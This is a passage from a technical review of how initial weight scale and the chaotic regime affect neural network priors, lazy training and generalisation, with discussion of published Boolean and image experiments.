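| Correct labels, one network | about 85% | about 50.5% |

With 32 hidden layers, the prior is close to uniform over the odd functions, and a single network's accuracy is about chance, as the prior-based account predicts. Averaging very many such networks still identifies the target almost perfectly, but an average over several thousand would get only about 84% of the labels right.

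When only the last layer trains, the final functions have exactly the distribution of the Gaussian process conditioned on the training labels, so a single network is a draw from the Bayesian posterior. This is the proportionality premise of the prior-based account, applied to real-valued outputs. When all layers train, the NTK determines the average final function, but the initial function comes from the CK, so the distribution of final functions is not the posterior for either kernel. A test of the account should therefore report the errors of single networks, since an ensemble could have low error even if the prior were almost flat.

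Zhang and colleagues also prove that a random initial function can only add to the expected squared error. The extra term equals the error that the same method would make if the initial function were the target. With a flat kernel and labels ±1, the squared error on unseen inputs is 1 for a network that starts from zero and about 3.5 for an erf network with $\sigma_w^2 = 4$. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017), which mostly analyses networks with at most one hidden layer, concludes that large networks with limited data need small initial weights to generalise well.

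Zhang and colleagues remove this error with an "antisymmetrical" initialisation, which cancels the network's initial output and leaves the NTK unchanged. In their experiments it sped up training and improved generalisation, including in networks outside the lazy regime. I think this is awkward for a literal reading of the prior-based account, because a network that starts this way always computes the zero function at initialisation, so its $P(f)$ doesn't indicate which targets it will learn. In lazy training, what the network learns depends on the kernel, and $P(f)$ is informative only to the extent that it reflects the same kernel.

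The theorem covers squared error and similar losses, but not cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Cross-entropy has no minimum at finite weights, so the outputs can keep growing after the network has fitted every label. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) identifies conditions under which wide networks stay in the lazy regime with such losses.

### Infinitely deep classifiers

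In *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022) prove that the sign of the prediction survives in the limit of infinite depth. They study NTK regression without bias terms and scale the activation $\phi$ so that signals keep a variance of 1. They find that the limit depends on the averages of $\phi(z)$ and $\phi'(z)$ for a standard normal $z$.

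If the average of $\phi$ is not zero, as with ReLU, the classifier generally gives every new input the more common training label. If both averages are zero, it copies the label of the nearest training example. Erf, tanh and sine belong to the remaining case, in which only the average of $\phi$ is zero. The classifier then acts as a weighted vote, in which an example at distance $r$ has a weight of roughly $r^{-\alpha}$, with

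$$\alpha = -2\,\frac{\ln \mathbb{E}[\phi'(z)]^2}{\ln \mathbb{E}[\phi'(z)^2]}.$$

When $\alpha$ equals the dimension of the data, the classifier reaches the lowest possible error as the training set grows, for any data distribution, even though its numerical output tends to zero.

The two expectations are the slopes of the correlation map at 0 and 1. For erf with $\sigma_w^2 = 4$ these are 0.846 and 1.53, so $\alpha$ is about 0.8. This is well below the dimension of seven-bit data, and distant examples get nearly as much weight in the vote as close ones. Such a vote works for a single-bit target, to which all examples contribute, but it would do badly on a target that varies locally. The theorem assumes continuous data on the part of a sphere where all coordinates are non-negative, so applying it to the Boolean cube is an extrapolation.

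These results confirm that the average prediction stays informative, but they do not apply to a single network, because Radhakrishnan and colleagues leave out the initial function, which they note amounts to averaging the predictions of infinitely many networks. Bias terms would also change the result. In a chaotic tanh network with bias terms, the NTK tends to the same positive constant for every pair of different inputs, and by their argument the infinitely deep classifier then outputs the more common training label.

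### When the kernel changes during training

All of these predictions assume a fixed kernel, but in deep chaotic networks of finite width the kernel changes during training. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) measured the NTK before and after training in ReLU and tanh networks. In the chaotic regime the relative change was large and grew with depth, so the theory was a good approximation only for shallow networks. Tests by Xiao and colleagues show that finite chaotic networks can still fail in the predicted way on images. On a simple Boolean target, however, a network whose kernel changes could in principle learn features that make the spectrum less flat, and so generalise better than its initial kernel implies.

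## Do networks trained from the chaotic regime generalise worse?

On simple targets, tanh networks that start deep in the chaotic regime generalise worse than those that start at its edge. The main evidence comes from the 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues, who measured the priors of tanh networks at $\sigma_w = 1$ and $\sigma_w = 8$ and trained networks from these starting points, first on Boolean functions and then on images.

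### The Boolean experiment

For each target function and each value of $\sigma_w$, the group trained 1,000 of the same ten-layer tanh networks it had used to measure the prior. Each run used new initial weights and a new random choice of 64 training inputs, and ended as soon as the network got all 64 right. The other 64 inputs were the test set. Training minimised cross-entropy with advSGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) from the group's 2018 work. SGD adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, and the batches here had 16 examples each.

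Mingard, Rees and colleagues explain in their supplement that the trained networks start without bias terms. Without them, $\sigma_w = 1$ is exactly at the transition between order and chaos and $\sigma_w = 8$ is far inside the chaotic regime, so the main comparison includes no ordered network.

On simple targets, the networks with $\sigma_w = 8$ made significantly more errors than those with $\sigma_w = 1$. The gap narrowed as the target's LZ complexity rose, and on very complex targets both did poorly. The comparison also included an unbiased learner, which picks at random among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training set and has an expected error of 50% on every target.

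The two settings also led to functions of different complexity. The group looked closely at targets with LZ complexities of 31.5, 66.5 and 101.5; the highest among $10^8$ random tables was 179. At $\sigma_w = 1$, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target. At $\sigma_w = 8$, the functions it found were typically more complex. The pattern was the same when all 1,000 runs shared one training set, so it does not come from differences between training sets.

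Stopping training at the first perfect fit gives a well-defined function to compare with the prior, but it leaves untested whether longer training would have reduced the chaotic networks' errors. Mingard and colleagues note that the training loss was often already very low when training stopped.

### Lopsided and balanced targets

The group made its targets by scattering a chosen number of ones at random over the table, and it used one function for each complexity score. It acknowledges in the supplement that this method strongly favours simple targets with very unequal numbers of zeros and ones. A score of 31.5 means 4.5 words on average, and a randomly scattered table can score that low only if it has very few ones or very few zeros, so a constant answer would be nearly perfect. For simple targets, the experiment therefore mainly tests whether a network prefers almost constant functions.

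The kernel recursion shows how much this preference should matter. Suppose the target is the all-zeros function and training reaches functions in proportion to their prior probability. In a very wide ten-layer network without bias terms, the average correlation between the outputs on two inputs is about 0.02 at $\sigma_w = 8$ and a little under 0.5 at $\sigma_w = 1$. If all pairs had these average correlations, after 64 labels of 0 the next label would also be 0 with probability roughly 72% at $\sigma_w = 8$ and 98% at $\sigma_w = 1$. The chaotic network, with $\sigma_w = 8$, should therefore get more than a quarter of unseen inputs wrong, which is much worse than the network with $\sigma_w = 1$ but better than chance.

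Other runs used simple targets with equal numbers of zeros and ones. In one set, Mingard and colleagues trained ten-layer tanh networks of width 256 on 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384 examples of 128-bit inputs and tested them on another 1,024. The simplest target was to copy the first bit. Networks with $\sigma_w$ of 1 or 2 could learn it, while those with larger $\sigma_w$ began to learn it only with enough data. As the targets grew more complex, up to the parity of all 128 bits and a random function, they became impossible to learn from this much data.

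These runs address two objections to the main experiment by showing that networks initialised in the chaotic regime also generalise worse on targets that are not lopsided and with training sets that cover less than half of all possible inputs. With 128 bits there are about $3 \times 10^{38}$ inputs, so even the largest training set covers almost none of them.

### Depth, small weights and ReLU

Adding layers also made generalisation worse once $\sigma_w$ was in the chaotic range, as the correlation map would suggest.

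In the published reviews of the paper by Mingard and colleagues, a referee asked where the transition to chaos was and whether anything special happened there. The referee also asked for runs with $\sigma_w$ below 1 and a plot of the ReLU networks' error against $\sigma_w$, and the final supplement contains both.

The error was roughly level below the transition, in the ordered regime, and rose above it, in the chaotic regime. Networks with very small weights have a slightly weaker simplicity bias than those at $\sigma_w = 1$, but this did not appreciably affect generalisation.

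ReLU networks are a useful control because their prior barely depends on $\sigma_w$. If large initial weights harmed generalisation only by weakening the simplicity bias, ReLU networks should be unaffected. Mingard and colleagues trained ten-layer tanh and ReLU networks on 32, 64 and 100 examples, with two loss functions. They used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

| Effect of raising $\sigma_w$ | Cross-entropy loss | Squared-error loss |
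|---|---|---|
| tanh | generalises worse | generalises worse |
| ReLU | little change | generalises worse |

The ReLU control behaves as the prior-based account predicts under cross-entropy but not under squared error. With squared error, ReLU networks generalised worse even though their prior stayed the same, so the size of the weights can harm generalisation in some other way. The main experiment used cross-entropy, so the ReLU result under that loss is the relevant comparison. The runs with Adam show that the effect in tanh networks is not specific to advSGD, although both optimisers follow gradients.

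### A learner with a cap on complexity

To see what a preference for simplicity can achieve by itself, Mingard and colleagues built a learner that is not a neural network. Its 100 training inputs leave 28 outputs undetermined, so $2^{28}$ (about 268 million) functions fit the data, few enough for a computer to list. The learner discards every function whose LZ complexity exceeds a cap $K_M$ and picks at random among the rest.

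If the cap is below the target's complexity, the learner usually cannot fit the training set. Its error is lowest when the cap equals the target's complexity. Above that point the error grows linearly with the cap, and without a cap it is 50%.

Mingard and colleagues then applied the same cap to trained networks by rejecting every run that ended at a function above it. At $\sigma_w = 1$ the cap made little difference once it exceeded the target's complexity, because these networks rarely end at functions more complex than the target. In $10^4$ runs, no network with $\sigma_w = 1$ ended at a function with a complexity much above 70, and none with $\sigma_w = 8$ ended much below 70. They write that the chaotic networks do not suppress complex functions enough to offset how many there are, so the error from complex functions can be as large as the unbiased learner's.

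The capped learner shows that excluding complex functions is enough for good generalisation on a simple target, without any help from gradient descent. It does not show that simplicity is the only useful restriction. With confidence $1-\delta$, a learner that fits $m$ examples with some function from a set $H$ has an error $\epsilon$ of at most

$$\epsilon \le \frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

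This bound depends on $H$ only through the number of functions it contains. A small set of very complicated functions would give an equally good bound if one of them fitted the data. The supplement makes this point with the example of a learner that knows how many ones the table contains. Capping complexity is an efficient way to get a small set because, under an ideal complexity measure, lowering the cap by one bit halves the number of functions.

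The cap also has to match the target's complexity, which a learner does not know in advance. A network with $\sigma_w = 1$ needs no cap, because its prior gives more complex functions lower probability without ruling any out.

### Simple functions that the prior disfavours

A function can have low LZ complexity and still be improbable under a network's prior. Such functions help to test whether training favours short descriptions as such or follows the prior. They should be easy for networks to learn in the first case and hard in the second.

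Mingard and colleagues tested this on functions of five bits, training on 16 of the 32 possible inputs. A network with $\sigma_w = 1$ learned the function whose truth table is 0011 repeated eight times, which outputs the second-to-last input bit. The function whose truth table is 1001 repeated eight times outputs 1 when the last two bits agree. It also has a low LZ complexity, but it never appeared in $10^8$ random draws from the prior, and the trained network did not generalise well on it. In this case the prior predicted generalisation better than LZ complexity did.

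The result was more extreme when the target was the parity of all five bits. After training on 16 inputs, the network with $\sigma_w = 1$ did worse than random guessing on the rest. A bias can cause this because every learner's error on unseen inputs averages 50% over all possible targets, so a learner that beats chance on some targets must do worse than chance on others. Parity is likely to be one of the targets where it does worse, since parity changes whenever any single bit flips and random networks seldom produce such functions.

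On seven bits with 100 training inputs, the group reports good generalisation both on parity and on the 128-row version of the 1001 table. They suggest that the larger training set may be part of the reason. The success on parity is hard to reconcile with lazy training, given the limit that Simon and colleagues derived for fixed kernels. That limit assumes inputs of ±1, so it does not strictly apply to these networks, which received 0s and 1s, but their kernels probably changed during training.

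### Predicting the outcome from the prior

The experiments above show that error and simplicity bias change together. Mingard and colleagues also tried to predict quantitatively which functions training would find, using only the prior and the target.

They start from Bayes' rule. If a function $f$ disagrees with the target on a fraction $\epsilon(f)$ of all inputs, the chance that it fits $m$ random training examples is about $(1-\epsilon(f))^m$. Averaged over training sets, the probability of ending at $f$ is then approximately

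$$\langle P(f\mid S)\rangle_m \approx \frac{P(f)\,\big(1-\epsilon(f)\big)^m}{\langle P(S)\rangle_m},$$

where $P(S)$ is again the total prior probability of all the functions that fit the training set, and the angle brackets denote the average over training sets of size $m$.

A sum over all $2^{128}$ functions is out of reach, so they group functions by complexity:

$$\langle P(K\mid S)\rangle_m \propto P(K)\,\big\langle \big(1-\epsilon(K)\big)^m \big\rangle_5.$$

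The first factor is the prior over complexity, and the second is the likelihood, averaged over the five functions of complexity $K$ that come closest to the target. To find these five functions, the group searched all of the about 276 million functions that differ from the target in at most five outputs, and sampled others that differ in more. They then scaled the results so that the probabilities add to 1.

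The likelihood depends on the target and the number of training examples. It peaks near the target's complexity, and the peak becomes sharper as $m$ grows. The network affects only $P(K)$, which does not depend on the target. At $\sigma_w = 1$, $P(K)$ is almost flat, so the likelihood determines the prediction. At $\sigma_w = 8$, $P(K)$ rises steeply with complexity, which shifts the prediction toward functions more complex than the target.

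Several steps in this calculation are rough. The formula $(1-\epsilon)^m$ assumes that the same training input can be drawn twice, but the experiments drew 64 different inputs out of 128. For a function with five wrong outputs, the formula gives a 7.8% chance of fitting the training set, while the exact chance is 2.9%. The group also guessed that the five best functions could represent all functions of the same complexity, and their only justification is that this worked. They measured $P(K)$ on networks with random bias terms but trained networks without them, though they report that the size of the bias terms made no substantial difference.

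The predictions nevertheless came close to the results of training for all three targets and for different training-set sizes. Using one function or 50 instead of five changed little. The supplement reports the fit as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows the more they differ. It averaged 0.27 and 0.28 between prediction and training for the two values of $\sigma_w$, compared with 2.26 between the trained networks at $\sigma_w = 1$ and those at $\sigma_w = 8$.

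The predicted and observed distributions do not match exactly. A referee had suggested that a test showing no significant difference between them would strengthen the argument, but in the supplement's t-tests the means differed significantly in all but two cases. With 1,000 runs per distribution, even small differences are significant, so the formula could still be a good approximation. The results do rule out the claim that it gives the true distribution.

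The match at $\sigma_w = 8$ is stronger evidence for the prior-based account than the match at $\sigma_w = 1$. If gradient descent were itself strongly biased towards simple functions, networks initialised in the chaotic regime should have ended at much simpler functions than the prior implies. They did not, and Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD cannot overcome the chaotic prior's bias towards complex functions. However, the prediction concerns only the complexity of the learned function, and two functions of the same complexity could differ in how many test inputs they get right.

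### Does gradient descent sample from the posterior?

The prediction relies on the proportionality premise, that training reaches each function that fits the data about as often as its prior probability implies. The group's main evidence for this premise comes from a 2021 paper by Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*. According to Mingard and colleagues' summary, the paper compared how often SGD reached particular functions with the probabilities that Bayesian inference assigns to them, computed from infinite-width kernels. The two roughly agreed for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on data consisting of handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews.

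Those networks had typical initial weights and learning rates, so the comparison provides little evidence about the chaotic regime. The 2025 comparison of trained networks with an approximate Gaussian process on seven-bit functions used squared error, and its description omits the value of $\sigma_w$. The evidence for proportionality in chaotic networks is therefore mostly the rough match between predicted and observed complexity.

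In theory, the tangent kernel can be much flatter than the prior when all layers train. A chaotic network could therefore generalise worse than its prior predicts, and comparing complexities might not reveal the difference, so a more direct test at $\sigma_w = 8$ would be useful.

The group separates why networks with so many parameters generalise at all from how to improve a network that already does. Their supplement cites work in which small batches improved generalisation by up to 5% compared with large ones. They count such gains under the second question, and do not claim that the optimiser is irrelevant. The effect of starting in the chaotic regime belongs under the first question, because it can bring a network close to the unbiased learner.

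### Handwritten digits and photographs

Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison on the ten-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR10, using 1,000 training images for MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR10. They used fully connected tanh networks of width 200 with two to ten hidden layers, and trained each network with SGD and cross-entropy loss until it first classified every training image correctly. On both datasets, test error rose with $\sigma_w$ and with the number of layers. According to the supplement, the results were robust to changes in learning rate, batch size and width.

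This agrees with what Xiao and colleagues found for deep chaotic convolutional networks. The fully connected networks here are far from the best architectures for images, but the group chose them because they are easy to interpret and can still fit the training data perfectly.

LZ complexity does not suit images, because they have no natural order for listing the network's outputs. The group used the critical sample ratio (CSR) instead. An image counts as critical if the network gives a different label to some input within a small box around it, and the CSR is the fraction of images that are critical. A high CSR means many images lie close to a boundary between classes. In $2 \times 10^4$ random draws of a ten-layer network, raising $\sigma_w$ from 1 to 2 already made functions with a high CSR much more likely.

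The change in CSR is weaker evidence than the change in LZ complexity that the functions became more complex in the algorithmic sense. CSR measures how often nearby inputs get different labels, so one would expect it to rise in the chaotic regime whether or not the functions became harder to describe. The change in CSR does show that the prior over functions has changed in a way that should hurt generalisation on data where similar images usually share a label.

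In a second set of runs, the group varied the complexity of the data by replacing between 5% and 80% of the MNIST training labels with random ones. They trained 1,000 networks at each level. On clean labels, the networks with the stronger simplicity bias did significantly better. Their advantage shrank as the share of random labels grew, as it had for complex Boolean targets. The exact set-up is uncertain because the main paper gives 1,000 training and 1,000 test images, while one note in the supplement mentions a two-class version of MNIST with 10,000 training and 100 test images.

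The image experiments extend the Boolean result to natural data, but they test its explanation less thoroughly. The group could not compute likelihoods for systems of this size, so it had no prediction of which functions training should find.

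## Is the lost prior the cause, or the size of the weights?

Raising $\sigma_w$ in a tanh network weakens its simplicity bias, but it also changes how the network trains. Larger weights make the initial outputs larger, the hidden features usually change less during training, and more of the random initial function remains afterwards. In a tanh network with ten hidden layers and no bias terms, the variance recursion gives initial outputs typically about 0.2 in size at $\sigma_w = 1$ and 7.6 at $\sigma_w = 8$. The extra test errors that Mingard and colleagues found at $\sigma_w = 8$ could therefore come from the weaker bias, the larger scale, or both. Experiments that change the scale without changing $P(f)$ can show how much harm the scale does by itself.

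### Lazy training and the scale of the output

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, define lazy training by comparing a network with its linearisation. If $h(w)$ is the function that the network computes with weights $w$, and $w_0$ are the initial weights, the linearised model is

$$\bar h(w) = h(w_0) + Dh(w_0)\,(w - w_0),$$

where $Dh$ is the derivative with respect to the weights. Training is lazy if gradient descent follows nearly the same path on the network as on the linearised model until it stops. The hidden features then stay close to their random starting values, and the network learns as a fixed kernel method.

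Multiplying the output by a constant $\alpha$ can make any network lazy. The weights then need to move only about $1/\alpha$ as far to change the output by a given amount, and over a shorter distance the network departs less from its linearisation. For squared error and a target $y^*$, the relevant quantity is

$$\Lambda(\alpha) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\big\|\alpha h(w_0) - y^*\big\|\;\frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2},$$

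and training is lazy if it is far below 1. When the network starts from the zero function, $\Lambda$ falls as $1/\alpha$. Otherwise it levels off, because training also has to undo an initial output that grows with $\alpha$. Chizat and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the initial output or by pairing hidden units so that they cancel.

This serves as a control because multiplying an output by a positive constant cannot change its sign. The prior over Boolean functions is therefore the same at every $\alpha$, so a change in the prior cannot explain any change in generalisation with $\alpha$.

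Generalisation does change with scale. Chizat and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden ReLU units on 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, whose targets came from a ReLU network with three units. The test loss rose with the scale of the initial weights and levelled off at the loss of the linearised model. They also trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha$ between 1 and $10^7$. Accuracy fell as $\alpha$ grew, then levelled off. A widened VGG-11 had a test accuracy of 89.7% with standard training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. However, the lazy network classified only 61.0% of its training images correctly, so most of this gap comes from a failure to fit the data rather than from worse generalisation.

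### Why the loss function matters

A ReLU network without bias terms provides the same control through its weights. If it has $L$ weight matrices, multiplying them all by $\lambda$ multiplies the output by $\lambda^L$ but changes no classifications, so the prior over classifiers stays the same. A network with ten hidden layers has 11 weight matrices, so doubling $\sigma_w$ makes its outputs about 2,000 times as large.

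A calculation with two inputs shows how larger weights can harm ReLU networks under squared error, as they did in the runs by Mingard and colleagues. Suppose that the initial outputs on the two inputs have a standard deviation of $s$ and a correlation of 0.8, that both true labels are 1, and that only the first input is in the training set. If only the last layer of a very wide network trains, its output on the first input ends at exactly 1. Its output on the second is then normally distributed with mean 0.8 and standard deviation $0.6s$. The chance that it is positive, and so correct, is

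$$F\!\left(\frac{0.8}{0.6\,s}\right),$$

where $F$ is again the normal distribution function. This is nearly 100% at $s = 0.2$, 91% at $s = 1$ and 57% at $s = 7.6$.

Under the prior over classifiers, by contrast, about 80% of the random networks that classify the first input correctly also classify the second correctly ($\tfrac12 + \arcsin(0.8)/\pi$), whatever the value of $s$. Squared error selects networks by the value of their output rather than its sign. When typical outputs are near 7.6, it selects networks with an output of 1, which is comparatively close to zero and is weak evidence of the sign on other inputs. The proportionality premise of the prior-based account therefore fails for squared error when the initial outputs are large, and accuracy can approach chance even though the prior over classifiers has not changed.

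Cross-entropy responds differently. If the output is $s f(x)$ and the label is $y = \pm 1$, the loss is

$$\ln\!\big(1 + e^{-y s f(x)}\big) \approx s\,\max\big(0,\,-y f(x)\big) \qquad \text{for large } s.$$

Inputs that the network already classifies correctly add almost nothing to the loss, and the loss on the others is proportional to $s$. Increasing $s$ further therefore only multiplies the loss by a constant, which has much the same effect as raising the learning rate. This would explain why the scale made little difference to ReLU networks under cross-entropy, especially if training stops at the first perfect fit.

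### Sine and ReLU networks on images

Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020), in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, studied how the scale of the initial weights affects networks trained on three image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Most of their networks had a single hidden layer of 1,024 units and no bias terms. They varied the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the first layer's initial weights, usually in steps of a factor of ten, and kept the output layer's initialisation fixed. They almost always trained with plain SGD until the network classified every training image correctly.

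With sine activations, test accuracy fell from a reasonable level to roughly chance on all three datasets as $\sigma$ grew, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Mehta and colleagues call this extreme memorisation. It also occurred in a network with four layers of weights instead of two.

Both proposed causes are present here. A large $\sigma$ makes the sine kernel nearly flat. It also makes the gradients of the first layer small relative to its weights, so training barely changes that layer. Mehta and colleagues support the first point with a theorem that bounds the expected dot product of the hidden representations of $x$ and $x'$ by $m\,e^{-\sigma^2\|x-x'\|^2/2}$ for $m$ hidden units. As stated, the theorem is false for opposite inputs, because sine is an odd function and their representations are negatives of each other. The bound holds whenever the dot product of the two inputs is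 not negative, which is true of images with non-negative pixel values.

Two further experiments help to separate the causes. In the first, Mehta and colleagues varied only the first layer's learning rate. At $\sigma = 1$, extreme memorisation persisted over a wide range of learning rates, and beyond that range the network stopped fitting the training data. A badly chosen learning rate therefore does not explain the memorisation.

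In the second experiment, they froze the first layer. The network is then a fixed kernel method at every $\sigma$, so differences in how far the features move cannot matter. The initial outputs also do not keep growing, since sine never exceeds 1. Test accuracy still fell to chance at large $\sigma$, although the frozen networks did not fit the training set perfectly. This is good evidence that a flat kernel can destroy generalisation without any change in laziness. When only the last layer trains, the same kernel determines both the prior and what the network learns. The result therefore fits the prior-based account, but it cannot show whether the prior would still matter if the features could change.

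ReLU networks also lost test accuracy as $\sigma$ grew, but the drop was smaller and levelled off. The prior over classifiers was identical at every $\sigma$, so this drop must come from training. Mehta and colleagues attribute it to the loss function and track it with a measure of how similar the gradients are within a class. For class $c$, the measure is

$$\Omega_c = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\big[\nabla \ell_i \cdot \nabla \ell_j\big]}{\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \ell_i\|\big)^2},$$

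where $\ell_i$ is the loss on training example $i$ and the averages run over the examples of that class. The measure is 1 if all the gradients are identical and 0 if they are unrelated on average. In the latter case, a training step on one example does nothing for the others. Averaged over classes, it correlated well with test accuracy as $\sigma$ varied.

For the output layer, the dot product of two gradients splits into two factors:

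$$\nabla \ell_i \cdot \nabla \ell_j = \big[(p_i - y_i)\cdot(p_j - y_j)\big]\,\big[r_i \cdot r_j\big].$$

Here $p_i$ lists the predicted class probabilities, $y_i$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and $r_i$ lists the hidden activations. Making the ReLU weights larger multiplies every $r_i \cdot r_j$ by the same number. That number cancels in $\Omega_c$, so larger weights can lower the alignment only through the errors $p_i - y_i$.

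When the outputs are tiny, all classes are equally probable, and every example of a class has the same error vector, so the alignment of these vectors is 1. When the outputs are huge, nearly all the probability goes to a single class. The error vector is then zero for a correct prediction, and otherwise it has −1 for the true class and +1 for the predicted one. If the initial predictions were independent guesses among $k$ classes, the alignment would be $k/(2(k-1))$, which is 0.56 for ten classes. Larger outputs alone therefore cannot reduce the alignment to zero. In a sine network, $r_i \cdot r_j$ also shrinks toward zero for different images, so the alignment can vanish. This fits the limited drop for ReLU and the collapse for sine.

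A low value of the measure does not show why a network generalises poorly, because shuffling the training labels also lowered a version of the measure based on hidden activations. For ReLU networks, Mehta and colleagues suggest dividing the outputs by a "temperature" that grows with the scale of the network. This leaves all classifications unchanged and should remove the harm done by the loss function.

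Differences in setup may explain why the ReLU drop does not match the small effect that Mingard and colleagues found under cross-entropy. Mehta and colleagues enlarged only the first layer's weights, which shifts learning toward the output layer and makes the first layer's features harder to change. The optimiser also differed, since Mingard and colleagues used Adam for their ReLU runs.

### Residual networks with batch normalisation

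In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) focus on the role of the optimiser. They trained 6,250 copies of ResNet-9, a small convolutional network with residual connections, on CIFAR-10. The copies covered 25 values of $\sigma_w$ from 0.1 to 2.5, five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds. In this main experiment, every run started with a learning rate of 0.001 and lasted 300 epochs (passes through the training set).

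With SGD and a batch size of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at $\sigma_w = 0.1$ to 58.6% at $\sigma_w = 2.5$, although training accuracy stayed above 99.5%. Training for 5,000 epochs barely changed the gap. With Adam, accuracy varied by only 4.3 percentage points across all values of $\sigma_w$. A well-tuned SGD recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and augmented images reached 94.2% at both $\sigma_w = 0.1$ and $\sigma_w = 2.5$, the only two values tested with it.

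These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and variance over the current batch of examples. If all the weights feeding into a unit are 25 times as large, the normalisation divides that factor out, so the initial classifier hardly depends on $\sigma_w$. The main exception is the output layer, where the bias terms have a fixed size and so matter more when the weights are small. Das and colleagues note that rescaling weights under batch normalisation can leave the function nearly unchanged. Their experiment therefore changes the scale of the weights while keeping the prior almost constant, and none of its networks becomes chaotic the way a tanh network does at $\sigma_w = 8$.

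The scale still affects training. If multiplying the weights by a constant leaves the function unchanged, it divides the gradient by the same constant. Larger weights then get smaller SGD steps, so the relative change per step is proportional to $\eta/\sigma_w^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At a fixed learning rate, this ratio falls by a factor of 625 between $\sigma_w = 0.1$ and $2.5$. Das and colleagues also varied the learning rate, so we can check whether the ratio explains the accuracies. The runs below used SGD with a batch size of 128 and no weight decay.

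| Initial learning rate $\eta$ | $\sigma_w$ | $\eta/\sigma_w^2$ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.5 | 0.00016 | 58.6% |
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.0016 | 64.3% |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.016 | 77.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 82.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 84.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 85.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 88.1% |

Two runs with the same ratio ended at almost the same accuracy, although their $\sigma_w$ differed by a factor of ten. Across all 15 combinations of learning rate and $\sigma_w$, accuracy rises almost steadily with the ratio up to 1, then falls to 84.1% at a ratio of 10. The drop from 85.0% to 58.6% therefore seems to come from a learning rate too low for the size of the weights. The ratio also helps explain the result for Adam. Adam's steps are roughly the same size whatever the size of the gradient, so the relative change per step varies only as $\eta/\sigma_w$,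 a factor of 25 over the same range.

Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training and not from the initial prior. Their results do not establish this, because changing $\sigma_w$ in these networks barely changes the prior. The additional experiments in their appendices do not establish it either, because they include deeper networks and networks with layer normalisation, which also cancels the scale of the weights, but no networks without normalisation. The study does show that scale alone can lower test accuracy by more than 26 points under SGD with a low learning rate, and that ordinary tuning can recover the lost accuracy.

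### Delayed generalisation

Training can eventually undo the effect of large initial weights if something makes them shrink. Das and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and is trained to make their product equal 1. Gradient descent with very small steps preserves $a^2 - b^2$. If the weights start at 1 and 6, training ends near 0.17 and 5.92, so the large weight has hardly changed. Weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero at a rate $\lambda$, shrinks $a^2 - b^2$ as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, and the weights drift toward the smallest solution, $a = b = 1$.

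In larger networks, the same slow shrinkage can produce "grokking", in which test accuracy improves long after the network has fitted its training set. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark produced grokking on MNIST by training a ReLU network on only 1,000 images and multiplying its usual initial weights by a constant. The network soon fitted the training images but at first did poorly on new ones. A small amount of weight decay shrank the weights into a range where the network generalised, after a delay roughly inversely proportional to the strength of the decay.

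The prior of a ReLU network depends little on the scale of its weights, so the early failure in *Omnigrok* is another case of harm from large weights rather than from a lost prior. It also shows that stopping at the first perfect fit, as Mingard and colleagues did in the Boolean experiment, can make a network look worse than it would after longer training with weight decay. For tanh networks, however, recovery under weight decay would not distinguish between the two causes, because shrinking the weights of a chaotic network also moves it back toward the ordered regime, where random networks favour simple functions.

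In 2023, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed a more general explanation in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They found grokking in a two-layer network without weight decay. The network first fitted the data using its initial features, as a kernel method would, and later learned features that generalised. The delay between these stages depended on the scale of the output, which controls how fast features change, and on how well the initial kernel suited the target.

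On this account, the two causes interact. A lazy network depends heavily on its initial kernel, so it can still do well if the kernel favours the target but fails if the kernel is flat. A network that learns features quickly may overcome a flat kernel. The share of the extra errors due to the prior may therefore depend on how lazy the training is.

### How much of the drop belongs to the prior

The ReLU control is still the best evidence that the prior matters for tanh networks trained with cross-entropy. The outputs of a deep ReLU network grow far more with $\sigma_w$ than those of a tanh network, so a large initial output is not enough to explain the tanh result. But the control is imperfect, because large weights saturate tanh units and, in a chaotic tanh network, make the gradients grow from layer to layer relative to the outputs. Neither effect occurs in a ReLU network, and these differences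 could affect training separately from the prior.

Under squared error, large weight scale also harms ReLU networks, and nobody has measured how much of the tanh networks' drop in generalisation remains once the effect of scale is removed. The cause of the image results at large $\sigma_w$ is also harder to identify than that of the Boolean results, because Mingard and colleagues trained their tanh networks on images with SGD, and the work on ResNet-9 shows that SGD can respond strongly to scale alone. They found that changing the learning rate made no substantial difference, which counts against SGD's response to scale as the explanation, but they did not run a ReLU control on images.

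### An experiment that would separate the causes

The most direct test would be to multiply each tanh network's output by a fixed constant, chosen so that the initial outputs have the same typical size at both values of $\sigma_w$. For ten hidden layers and no bias terms, the required factor is about 34.

| | Initial outputs near 0.2 | Initial outputs near 7.6 |
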